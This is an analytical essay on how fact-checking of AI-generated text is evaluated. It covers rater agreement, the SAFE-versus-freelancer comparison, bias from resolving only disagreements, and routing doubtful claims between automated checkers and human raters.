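Both studies used short biographies, which are full of dates, jobs and places. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested raters on harder material, 560 claims from a program's answers to 20 questions about the news. Some questions were narrow, but others were broad, such as one about the long-term effects of higher interest rates on the economy.

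Metropolitansky and Larson had six Upwork freelancers each label 42 trial claims and kept the four whose results were good enough. These four earned $15 to $20 an hour and received detailed feedback twice. They labelled every claim over five days, using nine or ten news articles per question, and could mark a verdict as uncertain. One of the two researchers also labelled all the claims independently.

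Krippendorff's alpha for the five raters was 0.49, well below the kappa estimates for the 2023 biographies (the two measures are similar enough for a rough comparison). Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where no rater was uncertain and 0.38 on the rest. Raters therefore have some idea of which verdicts are unreliable, and a study that asks how certain they are can treat those claims separately, though most studies don't ask. Some disagreements came from errors and others from reasonable differences in how raters read the claim or the article.

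Metropolitansky and Larson collected five labels per claim and used the majority verdict for 81% of claims. When a study has only one label for most claims, its results depend on how strict each rater is. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 88% of 49 claims, and each then labeled further claims alone. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of them had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model being stricter about overstatement. If they are right, another rater could also have rejected some of the 12.

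### What agreement can't reveal

If two raters disagree on a claim, at least one of them is wrong. The agreement rate therefore sets a ceiling on how accurate they can be on average:

highest possible average accuracy = (1 + agreement rate) / 2

The two raters who checked ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 agreed on 90% of claims, so their average accuracy was at most 95%. The two who checked Llama's biographies agreed on 74%, so theirs was at most 87%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, since two raters who accept every claim agree on 100% of them and miss every error.

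Raters can agree on a wrong verdict because they see the same evidence. In the news study, 13% of the claims needed articles that the four freelancers didn't have. If such a claim was true, freelancers who judged it carefully from the articles they had would all have wrongly rejected it. Metropolitansky and Larson found these claims because the researcher who labelled them had all the articles. They left that researcher's verdicts on these claims out of the alpha calculation, so alpha couldn't show where the freelancers had all been wrong. Similarly, two raters who follow the Wikipedia rule will both reject a true claim that Wikipedia omits.

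Instructions can have the same effect. In 2023, some of Google's guidelines for the contractors who graded answers from its chatbot Bard allowed them to rely on "your current knowledge or quick web search" and said a rigorous fact-check wasn't necessary, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example concerned dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. If a wrong dose sounds plausible, two contractors who follow these guidelines will probably both accept it.

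Measuring agreement between raters can reveal that some of them misunderstood the task, but not that they all misunderstood it in the same way. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of opinion labelling, agreement among student raters varied unusually widely from batch to batch. The researchers concluded that some students had misread the guidelines, and added a warning for the crowd workers who did the task later. Raters may also share a weakness for confident wording, which can make errors harder to notice, according to earlier work cited in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

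The published agreement rates also don't cover how raters split an answer into claims, because both raters receive the same list. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people split three German administrative documents into claims, and their agreement varied widely even after several rounds of detailed guidelines. The sample is very small, but the large share of claims that freelancers split or merged in 2023 also suggests that people divide text differently. Raters working from separate lists might reach different factual precision scores even if they agreed on every fact.

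Errors that no rater notices don't lower the agreement between raters. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from DeFacto, an existing set of human labels for factual errors in summaries. The researchers corrected the labels themselves because they didn't trust crowd workers with the task. They then told a language model to list as many suspected errors as it could and reviewed its suggestions. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

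## When people and programs disagree, who turns out to be right?

In the best-known attempt to answer this question, Google DeepMind researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with the Upwork freelancers' on roughly 16,000 claims from the 2023 biographies. According to VentureBeat, the two matched on 72% of claims. The researchers then sampled 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

DailyAI concluded that language models "are better and cheaper fact-checkers than humans are". The two percentages favour SAFE, but they leave its accuracy uncertain.

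### What 76 out of 100 implies

SAFE and the crowd workers disagreed on 28% of 16,000 claims, or about 4,500, and the sample covered roughly one in 45 of those disagreements. If the researchers drew it at random, the 95% interval for SAFE's share of wins is about 67% to 83%, so even at the low end SAFE would win about two in three disagreements.

Turning this into accuracy takes one more quantity, the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong:

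accuracy = agreed share × (1 − shared error rate) + disagreed share × share of disagreements won

If SAFE and the crowd workers are right whenever they agree, SAFE's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or 93%, and the crowd workers' is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.24, or 79%. The average of the two is 86%, the highest possible for any two checkers that agree 72% of the time.

These figures are maximums because they assume that people and SAFE made no shared errors. The people's figure may also be too high because both sides could label a claim irrelevant, so people may have been wrong too in some of the 24 disagreements that SAFE lost.

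| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | People's accuracy | People's errors for each SAFE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 79% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 90% | 75% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 86% | 72% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 79% | 64% | 1.7 |

SAFE stays about 15 points ahead in every row, because an error that both sides make lowers both scores equally. SAFE's own accuracy changes from row to row, and so does the ratio of people's errors to SAFE's. The adjudication is therefore fairly good evidence of which side did better on these claims, but much weaker evidence of whether SAFE is good enough to rely on.

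Sampling error matters less here than how often SAFE and the people are both wrong about the same claim. If that never happens, the confidence interval on the 76 puts SAFE's accuracy between 91% and 95% and the people's between 77% and 81%.

### Errors that both sides make

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Disagreements between a new diagnostic test and an established one can be settled by running a third test on only the patients in dispute and correcting their results. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, tells manufacturers not to use the corrected results to estimate a test's performance.

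Its guidance includes an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom are ill. The two tests agree on 211 patients, but they are both wrong about seven of these: they miss six ill patients and wrongly flag one healthy one. On the nine disagreements, the new test is right eight times. Here is how the new test performs in reality, and how it appears to perform if researchers resolve only the disagreements:

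| | In reality | After resolving only the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it classifies correctly | 212 of 220 (96%) | 219 of 220 (99.5%) |
| Ill patients it finds | 44 of 51 (86%) | 45 of 46 (98%) |

Overall accuracy rises by only three points, but the share of ill patients found rises by twelve points. Both rise because the six ill patients whom both tests missed now count as healthy. For a fact-checker, an unsupported claim is like an ill patient. If a freelancer and SAFE both accept an invented film role, the adjudicators never see it, and both verdicts count as correct.

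Resolving disagreements can only raise the agreement rate, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. If a coin had settled all of SAFE's disagreements with the freelancers, both sides would have scored 86%.

The remedy is to re-examine some of the agreed cases too. The FDA considers this necessary for unbiased estimates, along with a trustworthy third test to serve as the standard. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) also recommended testing some of the agreed cases, in a University of Minnesota technical report. Doing so wouldn't take much work in fact-checking. Suppose adjudicators had also examined 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed, and found three wrong verdicts. The shared error rate would then probably be between 1% and 8.5%, which would put SAFE's accuracy between 87%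 and 93%, leaving aside the uncertainty in the 76.

Medical researchers are not always this careful. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, still warns that retesting only the disagreements between two tests gives biased estimates. But some researchers do take care. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers used a third test to recheck 86 results on which a new test for respiratory infections and an established one differed. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases, or 64%. The researchers declined to say which results were correct, because they had retested only the disagreements and the third test had its own limits.

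### How often are both sides wrong?

Shared errors are plausibly rare, because claims on which everyone agrees tend to be easy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, thirteen language models matched a person's labels with an average agreement of about 0.89 on clear texts but only 0.66 on texts that other people disagreed about. Similarly, in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test that has two language models mark answers to riddles, the human markers disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers the models disagreed on, and on only about 3% of the others.

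In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reviewed 46 records where a model's label differed from the dataset's and found that the human annotators had made a good share of the mistakes. Counting those in the models' favour would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The researchers called that figure premature because nobody had checked the records where the labels matched, though they suspected that the model and the dataset were both wrong on very few of these, or none.

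Other evidence suggests that shared errors are more common in fact-checking. The two models in *CulturalRiddles* had about two-thirds of their errors in common. A person and a program probably share fewer, but a freelancer reading Wikipedia and a program reading Google's results, which often include Wikipedia, can be misled by the same sentence.

Later tests of SAFE also make the 93% accuracy figure look too high. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84%. If SAFE was also 84% accurate on DeepMind's claims, then SAFE and the human checkers were both wrong on about 12% of the claims they agreed on. This comparison is rough because the claims were different, the annotators also made mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival checker. In the EAVer tests, SAFE accepted 66%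 of unsupported claims. With that error rate, it could be 93% accurate only if no more than about 10% of claims were unsupported, but the freelancers had rejected about 42% of ChatGPT's claims.

A shared error rate of 5% therefore seems like an optimistic guess. I expect SAFE's true accuracy on the biographies to be between 80% and 90%.

### OpenAI's grader

OpenAI validated its web-using grader in a similar way in August 2025, for the chart of ChatGPT traffic that accompanied GPT-5. The grader extracted claims from model answers, and people who judged the same claims independently agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". It gave no count and didn't describe the inspectors, so the calculation done for SAFE can't be repeated here. The 75% agreement implies only that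 the grader and the people were at most 87.5% accurate on average.

The grader can also find more errors than people do and still be right less often when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 25 claims. The grader rejects 20 that the people accept, and ten of those are wrong. The people reject the other five, and all five are wrong. The grader has then found ten errors that the people missed, and the people have found five that the grader missed, so OpenAI's sentence is true. But the people are right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, because the grader rejected ten correct claims.

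The 75% agreement rate also fits poorly with the chart, in which the grader marked 12.7% of o3's claims as wrong. If the grader rejected a similar share of the validation claims, people must have rejected at least 12.3% for the two sides to disagree on a quarter of them. If both sides ever rejected the same claim, the people's share would have to be higher still. They would then have rejected more claims than the grader did, and many of their rejections would have to be mistakes for the grader to be right more often. OpenAI may instead have validated the grader on unusually difficult claims, in which case the 75% may understate agreement on ordinary ones.

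OpenAI's test of this grader doesn't cover the two-step o3 grader, with its own instructions, that OpenAI used on public question sets. The test also didn't check whether the grader had missed claims, because people judged only the claims it had listed.

These gaps matter because OpenAI still depends on this kind of grader. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate is roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. A language model with web access identified the errors, and OpenAI published no new comparison between the grader and people alongside the result. A grader can be wrong fairly often and still detect an improvement that large, provided that it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many errors remain.

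### Who adjudicates, and what they see

Who is judged right in a disagreement also depends on the adjudicators. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes its adjudicators unusually clearly, which makes the weak points easy to see.

They took two sets of news summaries that earlier researchers had labelled for unsupported content, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. The checker receives the article in this task, so it doesn't have to search for evidence. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every summary, quote any unsupported words and give a reason. Cases where the two models and the original label didn't all match went to adjudication. There were 41 in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval, of which the team adjudicated the first 100.

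According to the published breakdown, the adjudicators overturned the original label in 22 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 78 of the 100 SummEval cases. The SummEval figure is close to SAFE's 76. When both models opposed the label, the adjudicators sided with them 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. When only GPT-5 Mini opposed it, they sided with the model in one of 12 cases on QAGS-C and three of 10 on SummEval. They sided with Gemini in about three-quarters of the cases where it alone opposed the label, on both sets.

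Atasoy and colleagues then replaced the overturned labels and scored the models again. For SummEval, they assumed that the other 142 cases would have gone the same way.

| | QAGS-C before | QAGS-C after | SummEval before | SummEval after (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models match the label | 82.6% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini matches the label | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
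| Gemini 2.5 Flash matches the label | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The last column can't be right. Each model must match the label at least as often as both models match it at once, but the individual rates of 91.0% and 90.7% are below the joint rate of 92.4%. Recalculating from the breakdown of the 100 cases gives about 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini, so the published estimates probably understate how much the scores changed.

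The scores may have moved too far. Two members of the team, a computer science research assistant and an AI engineer, did the adjudication, and neither had experience in this kind of labelling. At first they worked without seeing each other's decisions, but they could see the original raters' label and both models' verdicts. Each model's verdict came with an explanation and the words it had flagged, while the raters' label came with no explanation. Atasoy and colleagues themselves think that the models' explanations can meaningfully influence adjudicators.

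The rule for ties made this worse. The adjudicators disagreed in about 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval ones, and discussed those again. If they still disagreed, a majority of five labels decided the case: their own two, the original one and those of the two models. When the adjudicators were split and both models opposed the original label, the models' label always won. The FDA warns against this in medicine, because a standard that includes a new test's own results tends to favour that test.

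The team also assumed that all the agreed labels were right, including those for 194 summaries in QAGS-C. If 5% of those 194 labels were wrong, Gemini's score would be about 92% instead of 96%, and half of its improvement would disappear.

Still, some of the original labels were plainly wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also found such errors when experts relabelled cases in which language models had contradicted a dataset. In one, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's presidential nominee in 2016, but the original label marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported. The experts reversed it. The paper used the corrections to estimate a lower bound on the share of wrong labels in each dataset. That is a sounder use of them than a new accuracy score for the models, since checking the cases where the models and labels agreed could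 only have revealed more wrong labels.

A better procedure would hide which side gave which verdict, and would show the evidence for both in the same form or for neither. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, at least kept blind labelling separate from review of the model's verdicts. Annotators first labelled everything without seeing those verdicts. They then reviewed the cases where the model had differed, read its reasoning and decided whether its label was acceptable. They accepted many of these labels, but the researchers didn't use this as their main measure of agreement. A person can find a label acceptable after reading an argument for it and still think another label is better.

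Suppose that 20 of SAFE's 100 disagreements with the freelancers were really toss-ups and that the adjudicators, leaning toward SAFE, gave it all of them. Splitting those 20 evenly would leave SAFE with 66 wins and shrink its lead over the freelancers from 15 points to 9. Twenty is a reasonable assumption, given how often Atasoy and colleagues' two adjudicators disagreed.

### Mistakes or rules?

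Adjudicators also need to decide what evidence counts. The freelancers had to reject any claim that English Wikipedia didn't cover, and an adjudicator who consults the whole web will count some of those rejections as mistakes.

The rate of agreement is evidence that this happened often. If two freelancers were each right 79% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 67% of claims (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21). The pairs in the 2023 data agreed on roughly 91%. Two people who are each wrong a fifth of the time can agree that often only if most of their mistakes are on the same claims. A shared rule would produce that pattern, but carelessness wouldn't, because two hurried people usually make mistakes in different places.

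Ambiguous claims may also explain part of SAFE's advantage, if the freelancers and the adjudicators read them differently. So could mistakes by the adjudicators, which would mean that the freelancers' accuracy was above 79%. In either case, a good part of SAFE's advantage would be weak evidence of how carefully the freelancers worked.

### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

The DeepMind paper described SAFE's performance as "superhuman", a word already in dispute when Yu (2024) covered the paper in *Google's DeepMind unveils 'superhuman' AI fact-checker, 'SAFE'* on 29 March 2024. VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, who suspected that SAFE had only beaten underpaid crowd workers, called the word misleading, "like saying that 1985 chess software was superhuman". Chess programs of that time could beat most players, but not the best ones.

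Still, the freelancers were better than typical crowd workers, and researchers had been using their labels as the truth. It is worth knowing if a program can do better than those labels, whatever one calls that result. SAFE was also a fairly weak checker, because it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, according to DailyAI. That model was modest even by 2024 standards, and it read only search snippets. Replacing it with a current model should help, although the checkers of 2026 still pass many unsupported claims.

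Marcus's main point still holds. The 79% measures how hurried people restricted to Wikipedia performed, not the best that people can do. The comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against a domain expert, or against a professional fact-checker with several hours and access to a library. VentureBeat asked for that comparison at the time. Saying that SAFE did better than the freelancers under the 2023 rules would have been accurate and uncontroversial.

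The chess comparison is a little unfair because someone who needs verdicts on 16,000 claims can't hire an expert for each one. A program that beats the available raters is useful to that person even if it does worse than the best raters. But calling the program "superhuman" encourages people to use it where they would otherwise have consulted an expert, and the evidence doesn't support that.

SAFE was also tested on a narrower range of topics than DeepMind used it for. The team later used it to score 13 language models on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics. But Song and colleagues point out that the only human labels it had been tested against came from biographies, where most claims are easy to look up. They don't accept that success on biographies guarantees success on the other topics, and the 100 adjudicated disagreements can't settle the question because they all came from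 biographies too.

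## Who is more accurate when the right answer is fixed in advance?

SAFE was judged correct on 76 of the 100 disputed claims, but nobody rechecked the claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed, so any errors they shared went undetected. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing the correct verdict on every item before any checker sees it. Google DeepMind used labels from trained raters (October 2025), and a team from Apple and the University of Cambridge planted errors in text (July 2025). In both experiments, a search-based checker beat the typical paid rater, but some details make its lead less impressive.

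### 1,918 sentences from Gemini

Jain and colleagues collected questions people asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024, and took 1,918 sentences from its answers. They used single sentences because good labels for whole answers are harder to get. One of their examples, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters saw the full answer, so they knew the elements were phosphorus and nitrogen.

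Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. If any of the three thought a sentence contained nothing to check, Jain and colleagues dropped it. They also reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

Then 475 people from Prolific judged the same sentences after a short tutorial and a quiz. They could search the web and spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence. Even if a sentence holds several claims, that is far more time than the 9 to 14 seconds per claim that Chiang and Lee's freelancers took. The Prolific raters also didn't have to follow the Wikipedia rule that put the 2023 freelancers at a disadvantage, and they could accept a claim if no reputable evidence contradicted it.

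Jain and colleagues trained the checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on step-by-step fact-checks by skilled raters. It passed a sentence only if it accepted every claim in it. In one sample output, about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it split the sentence into the claims that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of a person's daily need. It then searched, copied quotes giving an adult's daily need (40 mg) and the content of 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg), and accepted both claims.

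Single raters matched the reference label on 75.1% of sentences, the raters' majority vote on 80.6%, and the checker on 87.7%. The majority vote is the fairer comparison because Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. Against the majority vote, the checker's lead falls from 12.6 points to 7.1. It may be even smaller, because an appendix to the same paper gives the majority vote in this wave as 84.7%, without explaining the difference.

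The majority vote helped less than it could have. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was well below 90% accurate by either figure, so the raters must have made many of their mistakes on the same sentences, as the freelancers seem to have done in 2023.

The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the human raters. They could answer "Can't confidently assess", which counted as wrong, while the checker always chose between accurate and inaccurate and so got some credit for guesses. None of these percentages shows how often each accepted inaccurate claims or rejected accurate ones.

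### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The 50 runs also gave Jain and colleagues a measure of the checker's confidence. A simple program first discarded runs that broke the format rules, for example by citing a quote that wasn't in the search results. About 33 runs per sentence survived on average. Confidence is the share of these that gave the most common verdict:

confidence = runs with the most common verdict / valid runs

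If 34 runs remain and 21 of them accept the sentence, confidence is 21/34, or 0.62. If 33 accept it, confidence is 0.97. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because the checker used only two verdicts.

Jain and colleagues then tried routing, which they call hybridization. They kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to the raters. The figures in this table for the other 1,638 sentences are calculated from the published ones.

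| | Checker | Majority vote of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 sentences | about 92% | about 82% |
| All sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People also found the doubtful sentences harder, but their accuracy dropped by only 11 points, while the checker's dropped by 32. That difference is why routing works. It would be useless if the sentences that confused the checker confused people just as much, or if the checker were as confident when wrong as when right. The gain is easy to calculate:

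gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − checker's accuracy on them)

Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which raises the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but it is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues had no separate set of sentences for choosing the threshold of 0.62 and chose it by looking at results on the same ones. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave gains, so the benefit doesn't depend on that exact value.

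### Helping the raters

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of showing raters the checker's work, each on a separate group. On the 280 doubtful sentences, single raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Only showing them the search results and the quotes the checker had picked out, without its reasoning or verdict, raised this significantly, to 73.3%. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, this evidence lifted raters from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the checker was right, but adopted its mistakes when it was wrong. Showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided this but didn't help them, perhaps because there was so much to read.

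With a larger group of raters who saw the evidence, the accuracy of the majority vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5% and total accuracy to 91.3%. This is the best result in the study, but the comparison with 89.3% isn't like for like, because the larger group could include raters from earlier waves, while the unaided votes came from the first wave, when everyone was new to the task.

A third wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters from the same pool now scored 82.7% individually and 85.8% by majority vote, compared with 87.7% for the checker. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence, made single raters less accurate on the doubtful sentences (70.0% against 74.1%).

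| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 87.7% |
| New raters, unaided | 89.3% |
| Mixed group, shown evidence | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, shown evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, shown everything | 88.9% |

Judging by the third wave, evidence added about 0.2 points to practised raters' accuracy, so the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3% probably comes more from experience than from evidence. This is a rough estimate because the number of votes per sentence also differed between waves. The improvement may not come entirely from learning, since people who are good at a task may be more likely to return to it. Still, crowd workers' accuracy isn't fixed. The same pool was 12.6 points behind the checker in one wave and 5 points behind in another.

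Bonuses made less difference. A side experiment offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Without help, these raters scored 68.9% on the doubtful sentences, against 67.3% for raters with no bonus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they seemed to do better on the sentences that the checker got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). For people who already have a couple of minutes per sentence, low pay therefore explains at most part of the errors on difficult sentences.

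### The reference labels came from people too

Whether routing gained 1.6 points, or about 30 of the 1,918 sentences, depends on how accurate the reference labels are. If each trained rater was right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of three would be wrong on 2.8% of sentences, or about 54. Most of these would probably be difficult sentences, which are the kind that routing sends to people.

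If the Prolific raters tended to make the same mistakes as the trained raters, some of their 30-sentence advantage comes from those shared mistakes. The labels could also favor the checker, which learned from demonstrations by skilled raters and may have picked up their habits, although those raters came from a different pool. Jain and colleagues' review of the labels is reassuring, but it covered only some of them.

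The checker's lead over the raters is much larger than the plausible number of wrong labels. Even if we use the higher figure of 84.7% for the majority vote, the checker got 58 more sentences right. Its lead over single raters is larger still, at about 240 sentences.

### Does routing work elsewhere?

Rishub Jain later led two more studies of routing on a wider range of tasks, and neither found much benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared Prolific participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long texts, deception and facts. Both answered questions rather than checking claims. On the 952 test questions, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers.

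Accuracy rose more on the factual search questions, from 86.7% to 88.3%. This fits the DeepMind result, but the gain is only three more correct answers out of 180. On another set of short factual questions, the model scored 98.3% and the participants' majority answer scored 81.7%, so Xu and colleagues left that set out of the routing test.

The conditions that helped DeepMind were mostly missing. GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate overall than the majority vote, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

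Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, deliberately chose tasks on which people and models both make many mistakes. The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the majority vote was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always picked a correct answer when either side had one would have scored 78.0%.

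Real routers achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. They picked the best routing rule for each after seeing the test results, which favours routing, but the average was still 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence is therefore useful, but apparently not enough to identify the 12.7%.

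Help from the model made the problem worse. Raters who saw its three most likely answers, with reasons, were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. On the factual search questions, their overall accuracy fell by 26 points. The model had no access to search, so the comparison with DeepMind's quotes isn't direct, but the raters again seem to have trusted suggestions they should have checked.

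These findings agree with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The meta-analysis found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. DeepMind's gain is therefore an exception, though most of those experiments used older systems. A company that wanted to copy that gain would need to test whether its own checker's confidence and its own raters have the right properties.

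People are still a better second opinion than another model. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the raters'. A second model is easier to use than hired raters, but it will repeat more of the first model's mistakes.

### Errors planted on purpose

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a team from Apple and Cambridge added errors to one of two answers to each question, so they didn't need trusted raters to decide which was worse. They drew 100 questions from LongFact, the question set DeepMind had used with SAFE, and told GPT-4o mini to write two answers to each in five or eight sentences. They then changed one to three facts in one answer, such as a name, number or date, and tried to keep the style the same. They also corrected any obvious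 errors they noticed in the other answer. A judge had to pick the better answer, so guessing would score 50%.

In one pair of answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the better answer says the tower has eight storeys and tilts because of soft ground. The worse one says it has nine and adds that sabotage may have been involved. A judge who knows nothing about Pisa can still see where the answers conflict and so knows what to look up, while people who check one answer at a time don't get that clue.

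Three non-expert raters judged all the pairs. They called 18% of them ties, and picked the better answer in 76.8% of the rest. The team compared them with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, in three versions:

- With a plain prompt that asked for the better text, it scored 63%.
- With a longer prompt, which told it to write its own answer before comparing the two, it scored 78%.
- With a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE, it scored 81%. The tool gave GPT-4o a list of the claims in both answers, with a tick or a cross beside each.

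Leaving out the ties gives the raters an advantage, because GPT-4o had to choose every time. If the raters had flipped a coin for each tie, they would have scored about 72%, and the tool's lead over them would be 9 points instead of 4.

With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 8 points either way. The jump from 63% to 81% is probably real. The gap between the tool and the longer prompt is about three pairs, and if ties are left out, the tool's lead over the raters could be luck. The experiment is good evidence that a careless prompt makes the model a bad judge, but only weak evidence that searching helps once the prompt is good.

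GPT-4o also needed a procedure to follow. When the team gave it only a search engine and a code interpreter, it did no better than without them, whichever prompt they used. With the longer prompt, it often replied in a form the team's program couldn't read. It did better with the SAFE-like tool because the tool made it go through the claims one at a time.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers have also used planted errors to test domain experts, because nobody can argue that an error like the planted "nine storeys" is a matter of opinion. But the team could be sure only about the errors they planted, and they describe the altered answer as only "likely" to be less correct than the other. GPT-4o mini makes mistakes of its own, and the team corrected only the ones they noticed. For instance, the better answer about Pisa gives 1377 as the year the last bell was installed, although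 the largest of the tower's seven bells dates from 1655.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for GPT-4o to catch. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o probably learned from similar text, so when the smaller model gets a fact wrong on its own, the larger one may well make the same error. When a person changes "eight" to "nine", the result differs from what either model would have written. This could explain how GPT-4o reached 78% without searching. It wrote its own answer first and could compare the altered text with it, a method that works best on errors it wouldn't make itself. On errors that a model makes on its own, searching might add much more than the three points it added here.

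The bias is harder to guess for people. A wrong date is easy to look up but also easy to skim past, and planted errors appear in fluent prose just as natural ones do. The planted errors were also all small factual swaps, so this experiment can't show who is better at catching other errors models make, such as misstating causes, leaving out qualifications and inventing whole events.

Picking the better of two answers is also an easier task than judging every claim in them. A judge who catches one error out of three gets full marks for the pair. A judge who catches nothing still wins half the time. If a judge can tell the difference in some pairs and guesses in the others, the share it can really tell is:

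share really told apart = 2 × score − 1

| Judge | Score | Share really told apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63% | 26% |
| Three raters, ties as coin flips | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, longer prompt | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with the SAFE-like tool | 81% | 62% |

On this reading, even the best judge missed the difference in more than a third of pairs, although the texts were only a few sentences long and each pair contained at least one deliberate error. The score matters because developers often train models on choices between two answers. But it is little help in predicting how many false claims the same judge would catch in a single answer, without a conflicting version to compare it with.

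## How much of the disagreement comes from checking against Wikipedia alone?

A planted error, such as a claim that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, is wrong whichever source a checker consults, but the verdict on an ordinary claim can depend on the source. SAFE searched the web, while the freelancers it outperformed could use only English Wikipedia, so some of its advantage may have come from access to more sources rather than better judgment.

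Min and colleagues designed FActScore to count a claim as supported if a named source backs it, whether or not the claim is true. They think the source should be one the answer's readers trust, such as news articles for recent events or scientific papers for research findings. In a small trial, they asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language technology and checked the claims against an archive of the field's papers. Their own verdicts gave a score of 66%, compared with 74% from their program. For biographies they chose Wikipedia, which covers people well and rarely contradicts itself.

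### How a true claim fails

Zhao and colleagues give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which includes the claim "The Devil's Advocate was directed by Taylor Hackford". The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, so FActScore's program, which reads only the subject's page, rejects the claim. The 2023 freelancers could have accepted it because their rules let them open any page in English Wikipedia.

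Other true claims aren't in Wikipedia at all. Min and colleagues could confirm one, about Hibo Wardere's memoir *Cut*, only on Google Books.

| Checker | Director of *The Devil's Advocate* | Hibo Wardere's memoir |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program (subject's page only) | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The 2023 freelancers (all of English Wikipedia) | Supported, if they opened the film's page | Unsupported |
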